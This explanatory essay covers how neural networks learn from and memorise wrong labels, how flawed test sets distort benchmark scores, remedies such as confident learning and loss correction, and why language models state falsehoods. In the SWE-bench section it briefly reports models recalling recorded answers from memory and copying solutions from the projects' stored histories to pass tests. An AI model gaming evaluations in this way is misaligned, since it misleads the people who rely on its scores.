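The slope p(k) − q(k) explains the order. At the start, the network gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so every label pushes with about the same strength. If 40 of 100 dog photographs have random wrong labels, 60 labels push towards "dog" and only four or five push towards each of the other classes, so the network moves towards the right answer.

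Suppose the network now gives 0.60 to dog and 0.044 to each of the others, the ideal output for photographs that it cannot tell apart. The penalty is then 0.51 for a correctly labelled photograph and 3.11 for a wrongly labelled one, so the wrong labels make up 40% of the examples but 80% of the remaining penalty. To reduce the penalty further, the network has to separate the photographs by incidental details, such as a fence post in one corner, which a large network can do. Liu and colleagues proved that early learning and memorisation also occur in a simple linear model with many input dimensions, so the sequence does not require a deep network.

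*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports experiments on when multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, memorise wrong labels at random label-error rates from 20% to 80%. After five epochs, or passes through the training data, the network predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples at the lowest error rate and 83% at the highest. By then, it had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Accuracy on new examples peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23, while accuracy on new examples fell. After 200 epochs, the network reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

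Whether a network fits clean labels before wrong ones depends on how it is trained. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks trained on arithmetic tasks began to fit the wrong labels first when each training step used the whole dataset. A small network trained on MNIST in the same way did so too. The proposed explanation is that, under this kind of training, each wrongly labelled example can have a stronger effect on the network's updates than each clean one. Most practical training uses small batches, so the usual order, with clean labels first, probably remains the better guide.

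Early learning gives little protection against systematic errors. The 80 Shiba Inus labelled "fox" share a reddish coat, pointed ears and the same wrong label, so a network can learn that pattern in the early phase, along with the correct ones. Stopping training before memorisation begins would remove many random errors from the model's answers, but not this systematic one.

### Human errors compared with synthetic ones

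Researchers usually create label errors artificially so that they know which labels are wrong. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested how well this imitates real annotation. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, with three people labelling each one. They also had the CIFAR-100 training photographs, which cover 100 classes, relabelled by one person each. They call the new label sets CIFAR-N.

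They then made synthetic copies of the human labels with the same number of mistakes between each pair of classes. If people had labelled a certain share of trucks as cars, the synthetic copy had the same share of trucks labelled as cars, but those trucks were picked at random. Any difference in a model's accuracy should therefore come from which photographs received the wrong labels. The table gives the accuracy of models on clean test photographs after ordinary training. Models trained the same way on the original labels reached 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100.

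| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with matched synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three people | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one person per photograph | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever anyone gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one person per photograph | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

In the first row, taking the majority of three labels removed about half the mistakes. The 9% of labels that were still wrong lowered accuracy by five percentage points, while the same number of synthetic mistakes lowered it by less than one. The mistakes that remain after a vote are often ones that at least two people made about the same photograph.

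Wei and colleagues also counted how many training photographs each network had memorised, meaning that the network gave some class a probability above 0.95. Networks memorised wrong labels more readily when people had made the mistakes. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to mislabel misleading or ambiguous photographs. The gap between human mistakes and other wrong labels was only about one percentage point on CIFAR-100, and some specialised methods for noisy labels closed most of the gap on CIFAR-10.

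High confidence in a wrong label doesn't show whether a network memorised that one photograph or learned the mistake from similar ones. In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) tested whether networks still predicted a label when that exact example was left out of their training set. A network that predicts the label without the example must have learned it from others, while one that predicts it only after training on the example has memorised it. They trained 1,500 networks on the CIFAR-10N labels, each time leaving out a random 30% of the examples under study, and repeated the procedure with synthetic errors.

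The networks often predicted the human mistakes even when the mislabelled photograph was left out of training. Many of these photographs formed tight groups of similar images, such as deer that people had labelled "horse" and aeroplanes that they had labelled "ship" or "bird". (Lim and colleagues note that some of the "deer" look like moose, so even the original labels may be wrong.) The networks predicted fewer of the synthetic mistakes without the example, and frequently failed to learn them even with it.

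Lim and colleagues then generated artificial errors in tight clusters to imitate this pattern. When 35% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the training methods they tested scored 4.5 to 9.0 percentage points lower with clustered errors than with the same number of errors along the borders between classes.

### How confidence rises above the label frequency

Under the cross-entropy result, the model would give a Shiba Inu an 80% probability of being a fox, because 80 of the 100 training photographs are labelled "fox". The volunteer's screen showed 97%. Memorisation and ordinary overconfidence can explain the difference.

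The label frequency of 0.80 is for the breed as a whole. Each photograph usually appears in the dataset once, with one label, so the frequency of that label for that photograph is 1. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) defines memorisation as reproducing the label frequencies for each separate input. If an input appears three times and is labelled "fox" twice, a memorising model predicts "fox" two times in three. If the input appears once, the model always predicts the recorded label, even if it is wrong.

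The 20 correct labels on the Shiba Inu photographs should hold the fox probability down to 0.80. But a network can memorise those 20 photographs by their incidental details, which lets it fit their labels without changing its general rule. The correct labels then no longer lower the fox probability for other photographs, and a new Shiba Inu photograph with none of those details can receive a fox probability close to 1.

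Networks can also become overconfident without wrong labels, which adds to this problem. After a network classifies a training photograph correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by making the network more confident. The penalty is 0.105 at a probability of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. Guo and colleagues attributed part of the overconfidence they found in 2017 to this process. Networks fitted nearly all their training examples, then kept growing more confident without a matching rise in accuracy on new examples. The same process raises a network's confidence in a wrong label.

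Random labelling errors can also produce confident mistakes once a network has memorised them. The network may confidently misclassify a new dog photograph that resembles a mislabelled one. These mistakes are scattered, and the network still classifies most similar photographs correctly, whereas a systematic labelling error affects every new photograph of the same kind.

Wrong labels do the most damage on common kinds of input. Liu proved a lower bound on the error from memorising the labels of an input that appears several times in the training data. Other things being equal, the bound grows with the share of those labels that are wrong and with the square of how often the input appears. By this measure, mislabelling a given share of the photographs matters about 100 times as much for a breed with 100 photographs as for a breed with ten.

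The size of the final jump, from 0.80 to 0.97 in this case, varies between models. Hekler and colleagues found that newer image classifiers are often underconfident on familiar kinds of picture. A less confident model would still have answered "fox", perhaps at 80%, and a volunteer who did not know the breed would have had little reason to doubt that figure either.

### Evidence from language models

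Most of the experiments on image networks date from 2017 to 2022 and used models that are small by current standards. Studies of language models, which underlie chatbots, find some of the same behaviour. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews research on fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a narrower task. A 2022 study found that a language model called BERT first learned general patterns, then levelled off, and finally memorised the wrong labels. A 2024 study found that when 20% to 60% of labels were wrong, methods that adjust only a small part of a model were generally more robust than methods that adjust all of it, apparently because they limit how much the model can memorise.

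A model can memorise wrong answers and still answer other questions correctly. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on sums, some with wrong results, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct answer is 5485). The models first learned to add and later memorised the wrong results. By the end of training, they reproduced almost all the wrong results and solved new sums almost perfectly. Random errors in arithmetic are easy to isolate in this way because the rule is exact and a wrong result for one sum gives no information about the next.

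The type of error also matters when models are trained on longer reasoning. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), Havrilla and Iyer found in 2024 that many isolated slips in the training examples, such as a miscalculation, did little harm to language models, but even a few logical errors that corrupted every later step did much more.

The sharpest recent disagreement concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for improving models' reasoning. A model attempts a question several times, a program compares each final answer with a recorded answer, which serves as the label, and training makes the matching attempts more likely. Several studies in 2025 concluded that wrong recorded answers did little harm. In one, a model trained on supposedly 100% incorrect answers came within 5% of the accuracy of a model trained on correct ones when tested on a set of mathematics problems.

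Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the data behind that result and found that many of the "incorrect" answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the dataset recorded only one, and in other cases the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. A model trained on these scored 9.0% lower on the same test than one trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. Training on random numbers in place of the answers reduced accuracy further, to below that of the model before this training.

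The harm increased with the share of wrong answers. Accuracy was 1.5% lower when a tenth of the answers were wrong and 9.8% lower when all were. Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained errors. Five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. The tasks were limited to mathematics and database queries, where a program can check the answer. Researchers still disagree about how accurate that program must be, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that it need not be perfect.

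The wrong mathematics answers came, unusually, from the same model that Zhu and Kang then trained, which helps to explain the result. The model's existing mistakes often matched the recorded answers. It received 149% more reward on average than it did with correct answers, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards a model for errors it already tends to make and leaves it more confident in them.

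## Why tests miss errors learned from labels

A test score measures how often a model's predictions match the test labels, so the charity's classifier got credit for every Shiba Inu it called a fox. When a test set has the same labeling mistakes as the training set, a worse model can outscore a better one.

A test might contain 1,000 animal photographs, 60 of them mislabelled. If model A matches every label, including the 60 wrong ones, its measured accuracy is 100% but its true accuracy is 94%. Suppose model B correctly identifies the animal in 920 of the 940 correctly labelled photographs and in 50 of the 60 mislabelled ones, and its answers for the other ten match neither the animal nor the label. The test counts its 50 right answers on mislabelled photographs as mistakes, so its measured accuracy is 92% but its true accuracy is 97%. Anyone who chooses by measured accuracy will pick model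 A, which makes twice as many real mistakes.

The gap between the two figures follows a simple rule:

measured accuracy − true accuracy = share of the test where the model repeats a wrong label − share where the model is right and the label is wrong

For model A this gives 6% − 0% = 6 percentage points, and for model B it gives 0% − 5% = −5 percentage points. A model that named every animal correctly would score 94%, so any model that scores higher has repeated some of the labels' mistakes.

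Random label errors in a test set distort comparisons between models much less, because no model can predict them. With ten classes and a random 6% of the labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 97% would score about 91.2%, and one with a true accuracy of 94% would score about 88.4%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher.

In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) deliberately added systematic errors to training labels. When they put the same errors into the validation set, the held-out examples that developers use to check progress, the models appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong. The paper gives few details of the experiment, and Klawa works for a labelling company, but the result is what we would expect from how accuracy is calculated. The same thing happened with errors that were not deliberate in the scanned documents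 that Larson and Leach reviewed, where each classifier was marked correct for labelling 43 placeholder pages as advertisements.

### Wrong labels in ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets for wrong test labels. Software flagged examples that might be mislabeled, using a method called confident learning (described below), and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked them. For the two largest datasets, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked a random sample of the flagged examples. The last column of the table gives the estimated share of wrong labels in the whole set.

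| Dataset | Contents | Flagged examples | Confirmed by workers | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs of objects | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
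| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples, and at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The ImageNet figure of about 6% is for the validation set, which researchers use as a test set because the official test labels are not public.

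The definition of an error was broad. Five workers saw each flagged example and chose the recorded label, the software's label, both, or neither. The example counted as an error unless at least three of them chose the recorded label alone. Most workers chose the software's label for 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, both labels for 597, and neither for 293. No option had a majority for the other 598. In the film reviews, the workers couldn't agree on 552 of the 725 errors.

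The average of 3.3% is a minimum because the workers checked only flagged examples. To estimate what the software had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images. The experts looked up unfamiliar classes and spent 67 seconds on each image, while the workers had spent five. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet's validation images were unflagged, the errors among them add about 14 percentage points to the dataset's estimated error rate, bringing it close to 20%. But more than half of the errors in the unflagged images were cases where two labels applied, and only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a single better label.

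### What correction did to the rankings

These errors had little effect on how the benchmarks rank models, which is their main use. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 published ImageNet models on the original and corrected test sets and found the rankings largely unchanged, so a researcher who only wants to know which model is better on ImageNet could reasonably ignore the wrong labels.

Correcting the labels changed the rankings on the 1,428 images with a clear replacement label. NASNet, a large network, fell from first of 34 models to 29th. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. The larger networks had reproduced more of the systematic label errors. Thirteen models tested on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

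Both results can hold because the mislabelled images are a small part of the test. For example, a large model might identify 95% of correctly labelled images and 20% of mislabelled ones, while a small model identifies 93% and 50%. If 2.9% of the images are mislabelled, as in ImageNet by this narrower count, the large model's true accuracy is 92.8% and the small model's is 91.8%. If 10% are mislabelled, the large model's true accuracy is 87.5% and the small model's is 88.7%. Northcutt and colleagues simulated such an increase by removing correctly labelled images from the test. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 in true accuracy once about 9% of the remaining images were mislabelled.

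The size of the reversal calls for some caution. The researchers used a ResNet-50 to flag the ImageNet images, and they included an image in the group of 1,428 only if workers preferred the label the software had proposed. This selection probably favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, and similar networks. Northcutt and colleagues also could not determine why the larger models did worse. These models may have learned more of the errors in the training labels, or their designers may have chosen settings that scored well on the flawed test. The paper's suggestion that smaller models may be better for badly labelled data is therefore plausible, but it rests on simulated test sets and on models from 2021 or earlier.

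### Benchmark audits in 2026

Test sets for newer models have larger flaws. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Early second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

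Expert mathematicians made the early estimate, so expertise alone did not prevent the errors. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution may accept the author's mistake. That could explain part of the difference between 5% and 42%, although the two reviews may also have counted different things as errors.

Most FrontierMath problems are private. A model that has not seen a wrong recorded answer has little chance of matching it, so such errors mostly make good models look worse, as with model B. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test of 500 real faults in open-source software, shows what can happen when the answers are public. A model proposes a repair, and the repair counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests, so these tests act as the label.

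OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly in the tests. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

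The 138 problems were not a random sample. A model is more likely to fail a problem with a faulty test, so the share of flawed problems among the other 362 is probably lower. The audit still implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. Three experts had separately reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some original repairs or details of the problem text from memory. A model that has seen the recorded answer can match it even when that answer makes no sense for the question, which is how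 model A gets its perfect score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of its 731 public tasks to be flawed, while five software developers judged 34.1% to be flawed. The best models had scored 80.3%. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so those models must have passed some of the flawed ones. Some of the flawed tests were too lenient, so passing them does not prove that the models had seen the answers. However, some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

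Comparing models' answers can help find wrong answers in a test's answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which 12 models from three companies answered 5,406 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Among 69 disputed questions, the recorded answer was wrong in 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. This method takes little effort, but it would probably have missed wrong answers that the models had also learned.

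### Calibration measured against wrong labels

Calibration checks also treat the test labels as correct, so they have the same weakness as an accuracy test. Consider a model that estimates the probability of a fracture in an X-ray. Among the X-rays to which it gives 80%, exactly 80% show a fracture, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. But the annotators recognise only 70% of fractures, and they mark a fracture in 10% of the X-rays without one. The share of these X-rays with the label "fracture" is

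0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

Measured against the labels, the model looks overconfident by 22 percentage points. If a developer lowers its output from 80% to 58% to correct this, the model matches the annotators perfectly but now has a true error of 22 points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows that averaging several annotators or taking a majority vote does not, in general, remove the bias.

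That paper, from October 2026, also works out how to reverse the distortion when the annotators' error rates are known. Let a be the chance that an annotator marks a fracture where there is none, and b the chance that the annotator marks a real one. The observed share of positive labels is then a + (b − a) × the true share. Rearranged, this gives

true share = (observed share − a) / (b − a) = (0.58 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.8

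The same formula can replace each label with a number. An X-ray labeled "fracture" counts as (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5, and one labeled "no fracture" counts as (0 − 0.1)/0.6 = −0.17. Neither number makes sense as a label for one X-ray, but their average over many X-rays is right. The method becomes unstable when annotators are barely better than guessing. If they mark 55% of fractures and 45% of the other X-rays, each positive label counts as 5.5 and each negative one as −4.5, so results from small samples vary widely.

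The researchers tested this on four public datasets. They trained ordinary models on the original labels, simulated two to four unreliable annotators, and used those annotators' answers to recalibrate the models. The simplest method sorted predictions into groups and replaced each prediction with its group's average label. The table shows the expected calibration error against the original labels, in percentage points.

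| Dataset | Before recalibration | Recalibrated to annotators | Recalibrated with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

With two other recalibration methods, adjusting towards the annotators' labels increased the error on all four datasets. Correcting for the annotators' mistakes helped in every case but one. The researchers estimated the annotators' error rates rather than using the true ones, but they simulated the annotators, whose mistakes followed the pattern that the correction assumes.

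A harder test used the human labels from CIFAR-10N and grouped the ten classes into animals and vehicles. People's mistakes in these labels may depend on the particular photograph, which would violate the correction's assumptions. Recalibrating to the annotators' average answers reduced the apparent error but increased the error measured against the original CIFAR-10 labels. The correction reversed both changes. A developer with only the annotators' answers would have mistaken the harmful adjustment for an improvement.

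### Confident learning

The most direct remedy is to find the wrong labels and replace them. *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced the method that Northcutt and colleagues later used on the ten test sets. The method compares each label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on that example. To get such predictions for a whole dataset, developers split it into, for example, five parts, train a model on four, use it to predict the labels in the fifth, and repeat until they have predictions for every part.

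The next step is to set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average dog probability among the examples labeled "dog". If that average is 0.8, a photograph counts as a probable dog when its dog probability is at least 0.8. If it reaches the threshold for several classes, it counts as the most probable of them. Each class has its own threshold because a model may be less sure about foxes in general, and a single threshold would then make correct fox labels look suspicious.

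The method then counts how often each label goes with each probable class. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs labelled "dog" and 500 labelled "fox". Some in each group reach no threshold, so the method doesn't count them. Of the photographs labelled "dog", 720 are probable dogs and 80 are probable foxes. Of those labelled "fox", 380 are probable foxes and 20 are probable dogs. Scaling these counts up to the full 1,000 and 500 gives an estimated 100 foxes labelled "dog" and 25 dogs labelled "fox", for a total of 125 wrong labels.

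The method chooses the 125 photographs by ranking them all from lowest to highest margin, which is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. A photograph labelled "fox" with probabilities of 0.05 for fox and 0.92 for dog has a margin of −0.87 and comes near the top of the list. People can then check the first 125 photographs instead of all 1,500. In the ten-dataset study, this often cut the checking by as much as 90%.

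Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends on the true class and not on the individual example. It also needs a model that is usually right about mislabelled examples. When these conditions fail, it flags many correct labels. The workers confirmed as wrong only 54 of the 275 labels it flagged in CIFAR-10. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors it flagged there did not match those that people recognised.

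Rare classes are a particular problem for methods that detect wrong labels. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) made a small artificial dataset in which one class had only 10% of the examples, and mislabeled five examples in each class. A detector based on uncalibrated confidence flagged every example of the rare class as suspect. Calibrating the model first solved this, and calibration significantly improved four detection methods across 19 datasets. Calibrating on labels with similar errors helped less, but did no significant harm compared with no calibration.

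Confident learning fails completely on the charity's Shiba Inus. Annotators labelled 80 of the 100 photographs "fox", so a model trained on the rest of the data will give a Shiba Inu a probability of about 0.8 of being a fox. The margin is about 0.6 for the 80 photographs labelled "fox" and −0.6 for the 20 labelled "dog". Confident learning therefore accepts the 80 wrong labels and flags the 20 right ones. If the people who check the flagged labels do not know the breed either, they may change all 20 to "fox".

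### The Dawid-Skene model of annotators

When several people label each example, their pattern of agreement helps show how accurate they are. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard model of this in 1979. It treats the true label as unknown and gives each annotator a table of how often that person assigns each label to examples of each true class.

The calculation usually starts from a majority vote and alternates between two steps. It first treats the current estimates of the true labels as correct and uses them to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to estimate the true labels again, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing, but the final estimates may not be the best available.

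Three annotators, for instance, might be right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time on a set of photographs, half of dogs and half of foxes. The first annotator answers "dog" for a blurred photograph, and the other two answer "fox". If the animal is a dog, the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is a fox, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that it is a dog is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, even though two of the three annotators answered "fox".

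If three annotators err independently, their rates of agreement are enough to calculate the 90% and 60% accuracies without any true labels. Define an annotator's skill as twice the accuracy minus one, so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. If the two classes are equally common and each annotator is equally accurate on both, the product of two annotators' skills equals twice their rate of agreement minus one. Suppose the first annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The products are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The first annotator's skill is the square root of 0.16 × 0.16/0.04, which is 0.8, so the accuracy is 90%.

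For this calculation, we have to assume that the annotators do better than guessing, because a skill of −0.8 would fit the agreement rates equally well if the other two skills were also negative. More importantly, we have to assume that the annotators make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. Two annotators are generally too few without further information, such as two groups of examples with different proportions of each class.

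A shared misconception violates the assumption that annotators make errors independently. If three annotators with an estimated accuracy of 90% all label a Shiba Inu "fox", the model gives a 99.9% probability that it is a fox. Each extra annotator with the same misconception raises that probability. Their agreement on the breed also raises the model's estimates of their accuracy, because accuracy is the only explanation for agreement that the model allows.

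### Loss correction

Developers can also leave the wrong labels in place and change the penalty that training reduces, which machine-learning researchers call the loss. The correction uses a noise matrix, a table that gives the chance of each label for each true class. In the earlier example of unclear photographs, annotators labelled 30% of dogs as foxes and 10% of foxes as dogs, so the matrix is:

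| True class | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "fox" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Fox | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When a blurred picture is 55% likely to show a dog, only 43% of the labels are "dog", and ordinary training pulls the model's output towards 0.43. Corrected training first passes the output through the matrix, which turns 0.55 for dog into a predicted label frequency of 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.43. This matches the labels, so training leaves the output at 0.55. After training, the developers drop the matrix and use the model's own output, which now gives "dog" the higher probability. Another version keeps the usual penalty but replaces the labels with corrected values, like the 1.5 and −0.17 in the X-ray example.

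With the right matrix and enough data, this leads to the same result as training on clean labels. The developers must first obtain the matrix, either by having experts check a sample or by estimating it with confident learning or the Dawid-Skene model. If they estimate it, they also rely on the assumptions of those methods.

The usual matrix also gives every dog the same chance of a wrong label. Suppose the charity's only errors are 80 Shiba Inus labeled "fox" among its 4,000 dogs. The matrix then gives every dog a 2% chance of being labeled "fox", but the rate for Shiba Inus is 80%. Because 20% of the breed's labels are "dog", corrected training fits a dog probability p for the breed such that 0.98 × p = 0.20. This gives p = 0.204, so the correction raises the model's dog probability only from 20% to 20.4%, and the model still predicts "fox".

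### Errors that every source shares

A separate noise matrix for each kind of photograph could describe the Shiba Inus correctly, with an error rate of 80% for that breed. But we can't determine this rate from the labels alone. If 80% of the labels on a group of similar photographs are "fox", the group may be 80% foxes with perfect labels, or it may be all dogs, 80% of them mislabeled. Both possibilities produce the same photographs and labels. Any method that uses only this information must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

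All three remedies avoid the problem by making assumptions about the mistakes, such as that they are equally common on all dogs or that annotators make them independently. These assumptions are reasonable for slips and differences in skill, and the methods can remove many such errors with little effort. But the assumptions fail when all the annotators share a misconception, and the dataset doesn't show when this has happened.

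Evidence from outside the labelling process can reveal such an error, as the blood tests did in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The experts who reviewed ImageNet looked up classes they didn't know. They also examined images that the software had not flagged, and found most of the errors there.

This random check needs to be fairly large to catch an error on a rare kind of example. The mislabelled Shiba Inus make up 0.8% of the charity's photographs. A random sample of 200 has a 20% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 500 has about a 2% chance. Sampling each breed separately would require checking fewer photographs, but the charity would first have to know the breed in each photograph. In either case, the reviewer must be able to recognise a Shiba Inu or have a record of the dog's breed.

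## How language models learn to state falsehoods fluently

Each of the charity's photographs has a label that someone chose as the answer to a question about the animal. Most of the text used to train a language model has no such label, so developers train the model to match something else, usually in three stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next word in a large collection of text, and the label is the actual next word. In the second, fine-tuning, the model trains on questions paired with example answers, which are the labels. In the third, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's own answers, and the label is their preference. None of these labels records whether a statement is true. Training on them still often favours true statements, because much of what people write is accurate and raters tend to reject answers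 they know to be wrong. But where the writers and raters are mistaken, nothing in these three stages corrects the model.

### Pretraining on mistaken text

Pretraining uses the same penalty as the charity's classifier, so the ideal output is again the frequency of each label, which here means how often each word comes next. Suppose that of every 100 passages beginning "A goldfish can remember things for a few", 70 continue with "seconds" and 30 with "months". The model should give "seconds" a probability of 0.7, although goldfish can in fact remember things for months. (Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

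A popular misconception acts as a systematic label error because many writers repeat it in similar words. Typos and one-off slips differ from page to page, so correct text usually outnumbers them. Some text was true when written but has since become false. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* lists outdated information, errors and biases among the things a model picks up in pretraining.

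The best-known test of whether language models repeat people's misconceptions is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021. It has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and superstition, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, as we would expect if they had learned their training text, including its misconceptions, more closely. The researchers had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so 58% does not estimate its accuracy in ordinary use.

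Later stages of training have made this kind of error less common. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives common misconceptions and conspiracy theories as examples of what these stages reduce. This makes sense because the people who write and rate answers can look up a famous myth. But a high TruthfulQA score is harder to interpret now than in 2021, because the questions and answers have been public since then and a model may have seen them in training.

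### Falsehoods learned from accurate text

A plausible falsehood from a language model is called a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, use a theorem to argue that ordinary pretraining leads to hallucinations even if every sentence in the training text is true.

The argument is that a model that wrote only true statements would have to give them higher probabilities than false ones, and anyone could use those probabilities to tell the two apart. So if the training text does not contain enough information to tell them apart, a model trained on it will also write false statements.

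Suppose a model writes only sentences that each state one person's birthday, and there are 1,000 people. Each person has 365 possible birthdays (ignoring leap years), so 1,000 of the possible sentences are true and 364,000 are false. In the long run, accurate text would mention all 1,000 people equally often, but the training text happens to cover only 800 of them. The model gives each of those 800 birthdays a probability of 1 in 1,000. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible sentences about the other 200 people, so each has a probability of 1 in 365,000.

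Kalai and colleagues call the sorting task "Is-It-Valid". Half of its statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, and half are false and picked at random. A statement counts as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1 divided by the number of false statements, which here is 1 in 364,000. The 800 known birthdays pass, and every other statement fails. This misclassifies 200 of the 1,000 true statements and none of the false ones. Since true statements make up half of the task, the sorting error is 10%.

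The theorem then sets a minimum for how often the model writes something false:

writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of true statements / number of false statements) − δ

The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's own sentences that pass the threshold and the share of real text that does. Both are 80% in this example, so δ is zero and the minimum error rate is 2 × 10% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of its sentences give a made-up date and only one in 365 of those is right by luck.

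The factor of 2 arises because true sentences make up half of the task but all of the training text, so the rejected birthdays are 10% of the task and 20% of the text. If the model is calibrated, 20% of what it writes must also fall below the threshold, and nearly every sentence below the threshold is false. The factor also holds for false sentences that pass, because each makes up 1 in 728,000 of the task and the model writes it with at least twice that probability.

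The model could avoid these errors by never mentioning the other 200 people. All its sentences would then pass the threshold, compared with 80% of real text, so δ would be 20% and the theorem would no longer require any errors. But the model's pretraining penalty would be huge whenever new text mentioned one of the 200, because it would have given that sentence almost no probability. Pretraining lowers this penalty, so it keeps δ small.

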